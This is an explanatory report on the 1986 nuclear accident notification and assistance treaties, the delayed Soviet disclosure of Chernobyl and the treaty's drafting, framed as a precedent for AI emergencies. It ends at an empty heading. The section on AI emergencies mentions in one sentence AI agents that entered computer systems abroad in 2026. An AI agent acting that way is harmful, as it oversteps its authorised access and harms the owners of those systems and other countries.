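# Nuclear Accident Notification and Assistance Conventions as a Precedent for AI Emergencies

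## Background: nuclear accidents, the two treaties and why AI writers cite them

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. On 26 September 1986 states meeting in Vienna adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. The Early Notification Convention covers warning other countries of an accident, and the Assistance Convention covers helping a country that has had one. Both treaties work through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear technology.

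The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident at a facility under its control if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another state. The state must then supply the data its neighbours need to limit the harm, and the IAEA passes the notification on to other governments and international organisations.

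The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets out how a state requests, receives and pays for help after a nuclear accident or a radiological emergency that involves no reactor, such as the loss of a hospital's radiation source. Each state decides whether to ask for help and what to offer, and the IAEA is responsible for matching requests with offers.

Most countries have joined both treaties. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 132 states and four international organisations as parties. Of those states, 31 run at least one nuclear power plant and 101 have none, so for most parties the treaty is mainly a promise that other countries will tell them about accidents. The Assistance Convention has slightly fewer parties. The IAEA's status list, *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*,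 gave 128 in November 2023, and *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*, in the Dutch government's treaty database Verdragenbank, shows that Liberia, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined later.

### How a reactor accident reaches other countries

The United Nations' *Atomic Energy* page reports 417 power reactors in more than 30 countries. Each makes heat by splitting uranium atoms into lighter ones, many of which are unstable and give off radiation as they turn into other atoms. These unstable atoms are called radionuclides. Most discussions of accidents focus on two of them, iodine-131 and caesium-137. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its activity every eight days, so it is a danger in the first weeks after an accident. Caesium-137 takes thirty years to lose half its activity and stays in the soil, where crops and grazing animals take it up.

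In normal operation the radionuclides stay inside ceramic fuel pellets. Metal tubes enclose the pellets, a steel vessel or a set of pressure tubes encloses the fuel, and in most designs a concrete containment building surrounds them all. Shutting down the reactor stops the splitting of uranium, but the radionuclides already in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown this heat is around 6 per cent of full power, or some 200 megawatts in a large reactor. A day later it is below 1 per cent, but the fuel still needs cooling.

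If the cooling pumps fail and the water boils away, the metal tubes holding the fuel split and the fuel begins to melt. Elements that vaporise easily, such as iodine and caesium, leave the fuel as gas or fine particles. Steam and hydrogen build up pressure, which may break the containment or force the operators to open a vent. A sudden power surge can also blow a reactor apart without these stages, as happened at Chernobyl. The "source term" is the amount, composition and timing of the radioactive material released.

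Outside the plant, the material travels with the wind as a plume. A wind of 10 metres per second carries it about 860 kilometres in a day, which in Europe is enough to cross several borders. Wind direction differs with height and changes from hour to hour, so a release that goes on for days can reach countries on every side. Rain washes particles out of the air and can leave one valley far more contaminated than a neighbouring one at the same distance from the plant. Meteorologists can calculate where a plume will go, but they need a source term, and in the first hours only the plant's operator and its government are likely to have the plant data needed to estimate one. The Early Notification Convention requires the reporting state to provide roughly the inputs for that calculation, including the quantity, composition and effective height of the release.

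### Becquerels, sieverts and the event scale

The becquerel is a unit of radioactivity equal to one atom decaying per second. It is a very small unit; a banana contains about 15 becquerels of natural potassium-40. Accident reports therefore give ground contamination in thousands of becquerels per square metre, and large releases as numbers with fifteen or more zeros.

The sievert measures radiation dose as the energy deposited in the body, weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches, so that the dose tracks the long-term risk of cancer. Because the sievert is a large unit, most doses are given in thousandths, or millisieverts. The average person receives about 2.4 millisieverts in an ordinary year from rock, air, food and space.

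No fixed rate converts one unit into the other. A becquerel of iodine-131 in a small child's milk is much more serious than a becquerel of caesium-137 on a car park. Authorities need to know what has fallen, as well as how much, before they choose a protective measure (an official step to reduce exposure, such as evacuation, sheltering, iodine tablets or a food ban). Delay also makes some of these measures less effective. Iodine tablets work by filling the thyroid with harmless iodine before radioactive iodine arrives, and they lose most of their value some hours after exposure begins. A ban on contaminated milk can still help a few days later, though children will have drunk some by then.

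Governments use the International Nuclear Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990, to tell the public how serious an event is. The scale runs from 0 to 7. Level 0 means no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each step up means a roughly tenfold increase in severity. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant that lost its cooling after the tsunami of March 2011, have reached level 7. The country where the event happens assigns the rating and often revises it as facts come in. The duty to notify is older than the scale and does not depend on it.

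### What the IAEA can and cannot order

The IAEA has limited authority over nuclear safety. Under its founding treaty, the Statute of the IAEA, which opened for signature in October 1956, the agency must encourage the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensure that its own help serves no military purpose. The agency also writes safety standards, which apply to its own operations and to projects that use materials or services it has provided. They apply to a country's other nuclear activities only if that country requests it. Under the Statute, members "should" share any information they themselves judge would be helpful to the agency. A general clause also requires the agency to respect the sovereign rights of states.

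The agency's stronger powers concern safeguards, the inspections that check whether nuclear material has gone to military use. Where safeguards under the Statute apply, inspectors have the right to access the relevant places, data and people at any time. If they find a breach, the Board of Governors, the group of member states that runs the agency between its annual conferences, must report it to all members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. The Board may cut off assistance and call for the return of materials, and the General Conference may suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges. The same article of the Statute also lets the agency require health and safety measures in projects it backs.

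An ordinary national power programme falls largely outside that last provision. The Statute gives the IAEA no power to order such a programme to close a reactor, or to make a government evacuate a town or admit that an accident has happened. The 1986 treaties created a duty to notify, but that duty falls on the state. The agency's role under the Early Notification Convention is to pass on what states send it.

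### AI models, developers, agents and emergencies

An AI model is a computer program that its makers train instead of writing out rule by rule. They run very large quantities of text, images or other data through it and adjust billions of numerical settings until its output is useful. The model can surprise its makers because nobody chose the settings one at a time. An AI developer is the company or body that trains the model and holds the records of how it behaves. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction by taking actions such as running code or using websites. A model that only answers questions can do harm when a person acts on the answer, but an agent can act directly on other computers, including those in other countries.

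An AI emergency is an AI incident that needs a response within hours or days and whose harm crosses borders or may soon do so. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) sorts possible emergencies into the three classes of risk used in the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Malicious use would include a small group engineering a pathogen with a model's help. Malfunction would include an autonomous weapon misidentifying a target, or cascading failures in AI-controlled power grids or financial systems. A systemic crisis could follow if the major AI providers failed at the same time and disabled banks, hospitals and food distribution. Nobody has good estimates of how likely each of these scenarios is. The definition also covers AI agents that enter computer systems abroad, as some did in 2026, if the harm is spreading or could spread.

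### Why the nuclear precedent is in use now

Writers on AI were drawing on nuclear history well before emergencies became the main concern. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so explicitly. According to Hatz, writers make the comparison because both technologies have civil and military uses, both could do damage on the scale of a whole society, and the rivalry over AI reminds people of the Cold War. Much of this literature focuses on nuclear weapons. It discusses the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, and compares the supply of advanced chips with the supply of bomb material. Treaties on civil accidents are a less prominent part of nuclear history.

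Hatz also collects the objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes fast. She answers that a comparison can be useful without a close likeness, because it supplies concepts and warnings and widens the range of policies that people will discuss. It is also useful to know if a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of studying the nuclear record but a weaker defence of copying a nuclear treaty, which largely depends on whether each provision would still work for AI.

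There is now a proposal to copy the nuclear treaties for AI, or at least to draft agreements in advance. In a March 2026 paper for Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international agreement on AI is close to impossible at present. The United States and China put national advantage first, international institutions cannot enforce anything, and private companies control most of the information about what AI systems do and how they fail. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis might make agreement possible, but would leave no time to negotiate from nothing, so governments should have treaty texts and emergency channels ready.

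Chernobyl is one of their examples of a disaster that produced agreement. They write that it led to "binding conventions that Cold War tensions had previously blocked", partly because the IAEA already existed as a place to negotiate and partly because the accident drew attention to a threat to human life that crossed borders. The sequence of events supports this explanation, and the IAEA also traces both treaties to the accident. Chernobyl fits less well with their finding that durable reform is most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally, because the fallout landed mainly on the Soviet Union and the rest of Europe and little reached the United States.

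Wilkinson and colleagues study the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic in detail. They cite Chernobyl as evidence that a disaster can lead to a treaty. Whether governments then kept to the agreement and reported their accidents is a separate question, which requires evidence from cases in which they had something to report.

A government with a damaged reactor may have several reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of panic at home, compensation claims, foreign bans on its food, or exposure of military secrets at the site. Yet under the Early Notification Convention, that government decides whether the accident is serious enough to report. The threshold is "radiological safety significance", which the treaty does not define, and the IAEA has no notification to relay until the government sends one. The question for the nuclear cases is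 what a duty to notify achieves when a government has reasons not to report.

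## Chernobyl, 1986: Swedish detection and Soviet disclosure

In April 1986 there was no multilateral treaty on accident notification. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents, which the Soviet Union had helped to draft, but they were not binding. Soviet conduct after the explosion therefore shows how one government with reasons to stay silent acted when it had no clear legal duty to disclose. Moscow time was two hours ahead of Swedish time that spring, and several accounts of these days mix the two.

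### The first reports to Moscow

Reactor No. 4 exploded at 01:23 Moscow time on Saturday 26 April. Viktor Sidorenko, a Soviet nuclear safety official, later said that word reached Moscow in less than three hours (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Experiments at Chernobyl*). The first reports were badly wrong. In *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1986), First Deputy Energy Minister Makukhin reported that the fire was out and that staff were cooling the core. He also passed on the Health Ministry's view that neither evacuation nor other special measures were needed. The plant's director had told Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary for energy, that the reactor was undamaged, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), an annotated collection of Soviet documents.

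The government nevertheless formed a commission that morning under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy premier, and sent it to the site, where its members found the situation much worse than reported. According to *Accident and immediate consequences*, a chronology by the anti-nuclear information service WISE, General Pikalov drove up to the plant at 07:00 on Sunday in a truck fitted with radiation instruments. He established that the reactor's graphite was burning and giving off an enormous amount of radiation, and Moscow heard of this soon afterwards.

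At 14:00 on Sunday, buses began evacuating Pripyat, the town beside the plant, but the government said nothing in public for another 31 hours. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Cite Local Officials' Misjudgment* (1986), Shcherbina told reporters on 6 May that 1,100 buses had moved 49,000 people out of the area in less than three hours.

### The alarm at Forsmark

By then the first contaminated air was arriving in Sweden. Some of the country's 25 permanent radiation gauges registered a rise on 27 April, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). But it was a Sunday, and nobody looked at the automatic readings until staff returned the next morning, according to a cable from the US embassy in Stockholm in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986).

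At about 07:00 Swedish time on Monday 28 April, an employee set off a radiation monitor at Forsmark, a nuclear plant on the coast north of Stockholm, with shoes that had picked up fallout from the ground outside. The next person set it off too. Managers assumed that their own plant had leaked. The plant's head of information told Swedish radio that there had probably been a release, since they could not otherwise explain the readings, according to the Kyiv Post's *When Sweden Got Wind of an Apocalypse*.

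The times below are Swedish, converted from the Chernobyl times in an hourly log kept by the Dutch documentation centre Laka. By 08:00 staff had checked all three reactors and found nothing wrong, and they were measuring radiation on the grounds. The plant alerted the authorities at about 10:15. At 11:00 it ordered everyone over loudspeakers to leave, except those needed to run the reactors or handle the emergency, and about 700 people queued at a village sports hall to be checked for radiation. The operators prepared to shut down one reactor and start two oil-fired power stations in its place.

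Several findings showed that Forsmark was not the source. Radiation was normal inside the reactor buildings and at the stacks, and staff went inside the chimney to check. Rainwater in the hull of a boat two or three kilometres away contained radioactive iodine. Contamination was similar in several directions, whereas a leak from a chimney would normally fall mostly downwind. Studsvik, a research centre about 200 kilometres down the coast, had similar readings, and its managers at first suspected one of their own laboratories. By 13:30 Forsmark's radiology staff were certain that the fallout had not come from their plant. The operators cancelled the shutdown preparations at 14:50 and soon afterwards learned that Sweden's other three nuclear power plants had found the same contamination.

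### Isotope ratios and wind trajectories

The Swedish National Defence Research Institute ran a network of sensitive air samplers it had designed to detect nuclear weapons tests. When the institute heard about Forsmark at 12:15, it analysed a filter just taken from its Stockholm station. The ratios between several radionuclides pointed to a reactor accident.

Such ratios differ because a bomb creates its radionuclides in an instant, while reactor fuel accumulates them over months or years. Caesium-134, for example, forms when ordinary caesium in the fuel absorbs a neutron. This takes a long stay in a reactor, so weapons fallout contains hardly any. Six weeks after the accident, the ground in Sweden held about 0.6 becquerels of caesium-134 for every becquerel of caesium-137.

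The defence researchers traced the air's origin using trajectories that the national weather institute sent them automatically every morning. These trajectories use measured winds to reconstruct the path air took to reach a given place. That morning's path to Stockholm led back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, which excluded every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites as candidates: Ignalina, Rovno, Chernobyl, Kursk and Novovoronezh. The researchers reported their conclusions to the radiation protection institute at around 13:00, about three hours after it first heard of the alarm.

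Christer Persson, a meteorologist at the weather institute, made a second calculation on his own initiative with a newly installed research model. He traced the air to the south-western Soviet Union and faxed the result because he could not get through by telephone. He told the Kyiv Post that he had not informed his superiors, and that when Moscow did not confirm an accident, he began to fear he had caused a political crisis.

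Without Soviet help, Sweden could work out that a reactor had failed and roughly where, but not how much material had escaped or whether the release had stopped. Air force jets collected samples over the Baltic that afternoon, partly to rule out the remote possibility that a reactor-powered satellite had fallen from orbit. That evening a naval helicopter found the cloud between 200 and 1,000 metres above the sea.

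### Enquiries in Moscow and the TASS statement

Swedish diplomats in Moscow began asking questions that afternoon. *Saturday, April 26, 1986* (1986) reproduces a press report in which one of them said he had telephoned the State Committee for Utilization of Atomic Energy, the Ministry of Electric Power and the State Committee for Safety in the Atomic Power Industry. All three told him they had no explanation for the readings. In the American cable, the Soviet contacts also said they had no information. Other accounts, including the Los Angeles Times report of the following week, describe an outright denial. The version without a denial rests on the diplomats' own statements and is probably closer to what Soviet officials said. The officials may have been telling the truth, since few people in Moscow knew about the accident.

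At about 16:00 Birgitta Dahl, the Swedish energy minister, told a press conference that the radiation was not dangerous. She avoided naming a country, although contacts in her ministry told the US embassy that the Swedes were already certain the source was in the Soviet Union. At 17:30 she called Hans Blix, the Swedish head of the IAEA, and asked him to help find the site. He agreed to make enquiries.

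The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening through TASS, its state news agency. The Ukrainian Institute of National Memory says the statement was read on *Vremya*, the main television news, at 21:00 Moscow time, 67 hours and 37 minutes after the explosion. WISE puts a radio broadcast of the statement an hour earlier, and the US embassy in Stockholm puts the announcement about half an hour later. The delay was therefore between 66 and 69 hours, whichever time is used.

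*Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986) gives the text of the Soviet announcement, which said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, measures were under way, the victims were receiving aid, and a government commission had been set up. The announcement did not give the time of the accident or mention a release of radioactive material, and neighbouring countries could not use it to forecast where the cloud would go. TASS did report the number of accidents and faults at American nuclear plants.

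### What Soviet leaders knew

Shcherbina led the Soviet delegation when governments met in Vienna in September to adopt the two treaties. He blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would cross Soviet borders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*.

A misjudgement of the accident's scale is a credible explanation for the silence on Saturday, because the reports from the plant were false. It is much harder to accept after Sunday morning. The government would not have evacuated a town of more than 40,000 people that afternoon if it had thought the accident was minor, and Shcherbina was himself in charge at the site. Misjudgement can therefore explain at most about the first 36 hours of silence.

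Evacuating a town next to a reactor does not prove that anyone expected fallout abroad. The record of the 28 April meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, is better evidence, and the National Security Archive holds a translation, *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986). Dolgikh told the meeting that the radioactive cloud had spread for 60 kilometres, which would have left it far from any foreign border. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, corrected him, saying that it had reached Vilnius the day before, in the upper air. Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, is nearly 500 kilometres north-west of Chernobyl, towards the Baltic and Sweden. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, then said that the cloud was moving south and west. The leaders' accounts were inconsistent, but at least one of them knew on 28 April that the material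 had travelled hundreds of kilometres.

They also expected foreigners to find out. Anatoly Dobrynin, until recently the ambassador in Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party's general secretary, wanted a statement quickly, and several colleagues agreed. Andrei Gromyko asked for wording that would not cause excessive anxiety or panic. He also suggested giving special information to "our friends", meaning the allied countries that bought Soviet reactor equipment. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public came first. The meeting decided to publish an announcement in the press, but its recorded resolution contains no instruction to notify neighbouring governments or the IAEA.

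This record complicates the popular account in which Sweden forced the Soviet Union to admit the accident. Nobody at the meeting mentioned Sweden. The meeting took place after 09:00, because Dolgikh quoted a radiation reading from that hour, but the record does not show whether it came before or after the Swedish enquiries. Soviet leaders may already have been deciding to say something, although the Swedish findings may have hastened the broadcast and certainly made continued silence pointless. Shcherbina's explanation about cross-border spread is weak for Monday and uncertain for Sunday.

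Soviet officials had defended the timing of the announcement in other ways before September. At a press conference on 6 May they called it "timely". On 14 May, in his first public remarks on the accident, Gorbachev said that the government had released reliable data as soon as it received them. Neither claim fits with the 31 hours between the first evacuation buses and the broadcast.

### Blix's visit and the August meeting

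The Soviet Union did not begin sharing information regularly after its first announcement. On 29 April the Swedish ambassador in Moscow submitted a long list of technical questions and got no answers. The same day a Soviet embassy official in Stockholm asked the Swedish nuclear inspectorate how to put out a reactor fire but could give no details, according to the cables in the Reagan Library. The Swedes suggested asking the British, who had fought a fire in a graphite reactor at Windscale in the 1950s. Meanwhile, Swedish officials kept asking American diplomats whether they knew anything.

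Soviet disclosure changed substantially when Blix visited Moscow for five days from 5 May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reactor Fire Out, Atom Agency Says* (1986), the Soviet Union agreed to send the IAEA daily radiation readings from seven stations, one about 60 kilometres from Chernobyl and six along the western border between Leningrad and the Black Sea. It would also send wind speed and direction, air temperature and dew point, and the agency would relay all the data to its members. The government agreed to present its findings on the accident's cause at an international meeting and to discuss a worldwide early warning system.

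Blix said he was "emphatically" satisfied with Soviet candour. Morris Rosen, his director of safety, said they had so far received no systematic data on radiation levels. Blix also said the Soviet Union had informed the agency only late on 28 April, which contradicted a Soviet claim of immediate notification. Dahl had telephoned Blix that afternoon, so Sweden probably told the IAEA about the release before the Soviet Union did.

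The daily readings were new, but they were of limited use for protecting people. They began on 9 May, and most of the release had happened in the first ten days after the explosion. Border stations could also measure only material that had already reached them, and other countries needed the source term to forecast the plume.

The Soviet Union was more forthcoming about the cause. It sent a full report to the IAEA on 20 August, and a large team of engineers and doctors explained it at the Post-Accident Review Meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986), a British delegate's account, describes an audience too large for one room. Valery Legasov, who headed the Soviet delegation, called the accident a disaster and invited suggestions on limiting its effects. Governments were pleased with the result, and the IAEA's *Draft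 of a Final Document* (1986), prepared for the September conference, included thanks to the Soviet experts for valuable information.

The report blamed a sequence of carelessness, mismanagement and broken safety rules. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) shows that the Politburo had heard a less convenient explanation seven weeks earlier, on 3 July, when Shcherbina told it that reactors of the Chernobyl type were "potentially dangerous" by design and called for an end to building them. The Soviet government disclosed far more at the August meeting than in the TASS statement, but it still had an interest in how the accident was explained.

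The Soviet government also had something to gain from cooperating. Blix told a British minister in November that his early visit had helped the Soviet authorities reassure their own population (Henderson, 1986, *Mr Renton's Call on Dr Hans Blix*). Blix thought they would not have cooperated in this way even three years earlier.

### The warning time that other countries lost

A message sent when Moscow first heard of the accident would have reached Sweden at least 21 hours before the cloud, but given what the plant was reporting, it would have been reassuring. A more realistic comparison is a warning sent as the buses reached Pripyat, at noon on Sunday Swedish time. The cloud may already have been arriving by then, but the radiation protection institute would have been alerted 22 hours earlier than it was. It could have read its gauges on Sunday and spared Forsmark an evacuation.

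Earlier warning would probably have had little effect on Swedish doses. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection never thought iodine tablets necessary and did not advise people to stay indoors. Its main early measure was to keep dairy cows off the grass, and in late April outdoor grazing had only just begun in the south. High readings of iodine in dairy milk were around a tenth of the permitted level. If the reactor had exploded in July, cows across the country would have been eating contaminated grass before anyone knew. Earlier warning also could not have prevented caesium from reaching the ground. Rain deposited large amounts around Gävle and Sundsvall, and the meat of many reindeer in the worst areas later contained more than thirty times the permitted concentration.

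Earlier notice would have helped Poland more. Its government said that the cloud crossed the north-east of the country on Monday 28 April. Poles learned of the accident that evening from Western radio, and on Tuesday the authorities decided to give iodine tablets to children in the north-east. By the government's dating, a message from Moscow on Sunday afternoon would have arrived about half a day before the cloud, when the tablets would have been most effective.

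## Negotiating the Early Notification Convention in 1986

On 21 May 1986, less than four weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene government experts to draft two agreements, one on notification and one on assistance. Australia had been pressing for negotiations since early May. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, chaired by the Dutch ambassador L.H.J.B. van Gorkom. Ten international organisations also took part. The experts approved both texts by consensus on the last afternoon. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains their drafts and a summary of the final session.

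The IAEA's General Conference adopted the treaties at a special session on 26 September, five months after the accident. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed them at once, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Why the drafting took only four weeks

Much of the groundwork already existed. In 1982 the IAEA had set up two expert groups to write guidelines, which Szasz's *International Atomic Energy Agency* (online edition 2017) dates to 1983 and 1984. One set, INFCIRC/310, covered mutual assistance in an emergency. The other, INFCIRC/321, covered which events to report, how neighbours should plan together and what information they should exchange when radioactive material crosses a border. The United States had also made a proposal in 1981, but its expert said governments had not been ready for treaties until 1986. By the time the experts met, they had working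 drafts of both agreements, which the IAEA later published with the guidelines.

The guidelines were not binding. When reporters asked Blix what difference the new treaty would have made in April, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". Under a binding rule, a state that stays silent breaks a commitment to other states. Governments still have motives to stay silent after an accident, however, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how clearly it applies to that accident.

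The experts also limited the treaty's scope. It covers warnings and data, but it sets no common radiation limits and leaves out compensation for damage abroad, which Austria's expert wanted governments to take up urgently afterwards. The hardest dispute, over accidents with nuclear weapons, ended on the last day with an article that makes notification of such accidents voluntary. Because the experts worked by consensus, any government could hold up the text, and several gave up proposals they cared about to get it finished. Blix called the result the "common denominator that was achievable today".

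Governments also wanted a quick agreement to protect their nuclear industries. Italy's expert told the meeting that his government would struggle to keep developing nuclear power without public support. Indonesia's expert expected the treaties to restore full confidence in the safety of nuclear power. Many delegations made the same point at the September conference, and Blix said that the agency's members were unwilling to dismantle nuclear power. This motive gave governments less reason to insist on strict terms, since a signed treaty would reassure the public with or without them.

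Finally, the treaty could take effect before most parliaments had looked at it. Article 12 required only three states to consent, followed by a thirty-day wait. Argentina's expert had found that number worryingly low. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented by signature alone on 26 September, so the treaty entered into force on 27 October.

Under Article 13, other states could declare that they would apply the treaty provisionally. Declarations deposited with the IAEA show that West Germany, Greece, the United Kingdom and the Soviet republics of Ukraine and Belarus applied it from the day of signature, and the Netherlands from 27 October. Ratification took longer. The Soviet Union ratified in December 1986, the United States in 1988, the United Kingdom in 1990 and Belgium in 1999.

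### When a state must notify

The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Under Article 1, the duty to notify arises when an accident meets three conditions:

- The accident involves a listed facility or activity of the state, or of a person or company under its jurisdiction or control. The list covers reactors "wherever located", fuel cycle plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioisotopes used in farming, industry, medicine and research, and radioisotopes that power spacecraft.
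- Radioactive material is escaping or is likely to escape.
- The release has crossed an international border or may cross one, and it "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The treaty gives no figure in becquerels or sieverts for the last condition. It does not define "accident" either, and Australia's expert stated for the record that he took the word to include sabotage and terrorist attacks. The Dutch expert found "transboundary" unclear, because a reactor that falls from orbit need not cross a border in the legal sense, but he read the term as covering that case.

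Article 2 then imposes two duties. The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any country the release may affect of the type of accident, its time and its location. It must then "promptly" provide the more detailed data listed in Article 5. In both cases, it may contact other countries directly or through the agency. This allows a government to raise the alarm before it understands the accident, but the article doesn't define "forthwith" or "promptly" in hours.

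### A hypothetical release

Suppose a reactor 40 kilometres from a border loses its cooling pumps at 02:00. At 05:00 the operators conclude that they will have to vent the containment building at about 09:00. The wind is blowing towards the border at 5 metres per second, so the plume would cross it shortly after 11:00. The government orders everyone within five kilometres of the plant to leave.

In a hypothetical case, a reactor on the Article 1 list is likely to release radioactive material, and the wind would carry it over the border. The government's scientists estimate that people just across the border would receive about 1 millisievert in the first week, less than half of what an average person receives from natural sources in a year. Officials could reasonably call that dose insignificant, or call it significant because the neighbouring country might want to keep its dairy cows indoors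 and the estimate might be ten times too low. Article 1 does not settle which judgment is right, although the words "could be" favour notifying.

If the officials notify the neighbour at 05:30, it has more than five and a half hours to prepare, compared with a little over two if they wait until the vent opens. The treaty covers releases that are only likely, so the duty to notify can begin before anything has escaped.

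The detailed data come next. Article 5 has eight items, and the state might be able to send the following at 06:00:

| Item in Article 5 | Possible content at 06:00 |
|---|---|
| Time, exact location where appropriate, and nature of the accident | Loss of cooling at 02:00, with the plant's coordinates |
| Facility or activity involved | Power reactor, with its type and output |
| Assumed or established cause, and foreseeable development | Power failure at the pumps, cause unknown; venting expected at 09:00 |
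| General characteristics of the release, including its quantity, composition and effective height | Rough estimate for iodine-131 and caesium-137, leaving from a 100-metre stack |
| Current and forecast weather and water conditions | Wind towards the border at 5 metres per second, rain in the afternoon |
| Results of environmental monitoring | Normal readings so far |
| Protective measures taken or planned outside the site | Evacuation to five kilometres |
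| Predicted behaviour of the release over time | Venting for about six hours |

The state must provide only the data "then available" to it. If it has no estimate of the release, it can omit one without breaching the treaty, even though forecasters abroad depend on that estimate. The state must also send further information at appropriate intervals, including on the emergency's actual or expected end.

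Countries that receive the data may use them without restriction unless the notifying state provided them in confidence. According to Argentina's expert, the first version of this clause would have had recipients promise to use the information to protect health, and not for political or commercial ends. He complained that the final version instead lets the accident state restrict how others use its data, which he feared might hinder legitimate uses. In the hypothetical case, a neighbour that received the release estimate in confidence might be unable to tell its farmers why they should bring in their cows.

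The French expert claimed a wider exception, saying that in his government's view a state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its national security. The treaty contains no such exception, and outsiders would find it hard to test such a claim.

### The IAEA's relay and the remaining duties

Under Article 4 the IAEA must pass a notification on "forthwith" to the parties, its own members, other states that the release may affect and the relevant international organisations. It provides the detailed data to any party, member or organisation that asks. Argentina's expert noticed that a country that is neither a party nor an IAEA member would receive the agency's alert but could not claim the data from it. The state where the accident happened would still have to give that country the data under Article 2, so this gap matters mainly if that state relies on the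 agency to deliver them.

Under Article 6, an affected country may ask for more information or for consultations, and the accident state must respond promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". Article 7 requires each party to name the authorities and the contact point that send and receive notifications. These contact points, and one at the IAEA, must be available at all times, and the agency keeps the list up to date. With a contact point, other countries do not have to search for someone to ask, as Swedish diplomats did in Moscow, though the person on duty may know no more than the officials the diplomats reached.

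Under Article 8, a party that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear state outside the treaty can ask the IAEA to investigate how to set up a suitable radiation monitoring system. The system would give the country some chance of detecting a release that nobody was obliged to report. Argentina's expert objected that the article did not say what the country should do with its measurements or whom it should send them to.

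Articles 9 and 10 allow other agreements between the parties. Sweden's expert expected neighbours to use such agreements to set the exact trigger levels that the general treaty lacked. Iran's expert wanted Article 9 to mention advance emergency planning, because he thought a warning would help only countries that had already made plans. The American expert opposed the wording, and Iran withdrew it.

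Under Article 11, countries that disagree about the treaty must first consult each other. If they have not settled the matter within a year, either side can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. A state can opt out of both procedures when it joins, and more than 30 parties have done so, including the United States, Russia, China, France and India. Even between states that have accepted the procedures, a case could begin only long after the accident, too late to help a country waiting for a radioactive plume, though a judgment might affect how governments behave next time.

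The treaty gives the IAEA no right to inspect an accident site or to check what the accident state reports. It also contains no penalty for reporting late or not at all.

### Italy's objection to the threshold

Italy's expert refused to join the consensus on Article 1. He said it would require a state to notify others only if the state judged that its accident both had an effect across the border and was radiologically significant outside its own territory. He argued that a state should warn other countries while those questions were still open, so that they had time to prepare, and that the duty to notify should last until it was clear that the accident would not affect anyone else.

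Article 1 does not expressly give the accident state the decision on whether notification is required. But in the first hours nobody else has the plant data, and the Dutch expert agreed that the decision lay "in the first instance" with that state. It would have to decide both what counted as significant and how likely the release was to reach another country. A neighbour could argue afterwards that notification had clearly been required, but only through the slow and optional procedure in Article 11.

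Switzerland's expert added that countries would read "radiological safety significance" in different ways. After Chernobyl, European governments had interpreted the same international radiation principles and limits very differently. He asked that the IAEA work with the World Health Organization to define the phrase in concrete terms. Canada and Portugal also wanted the Board to clarify it, and Austria called for a definition as soon as possible after adoption.

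The American expert defended the arrangement, arguing that it put the duty on the state that would be best informed about the accident and that a single responsible state would avoid confusion in a crisis. This is a good reason for making the accident state send the message, but a weaker one for leaving the threshold undefined, because a well-informed government could apply a numerical limit at least as easily as a vague one. As a partial remedy, Australia's expert suggested reading the doubtful terms generously and presuming that a state should notify, but the treaty does not include that presumption.

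Shcherbina attributed the Soviet delay to a failure to foresee contamination abroad. Under the convention, a government that sincerely made that mistake could have kept silent and argued that Article 1 did not apply. The evidence casts doubt on his explanation, but no other country could have disproved it that weekend. According to the Los Angeles Times, Soviet officials left it unclear whether the treaty would have changed anything.

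Italy still signed the convention in September 1986. When it ratified in 1990, it declared that Article 1 was unsatisfactory and that states should report every accident, including those with only domestic consequences. Saudi Arabia had made a similar declaration in 1989. The IAEA lists both declarations, but neither changes what other parties must do.

### The wider triggers that governments rejected

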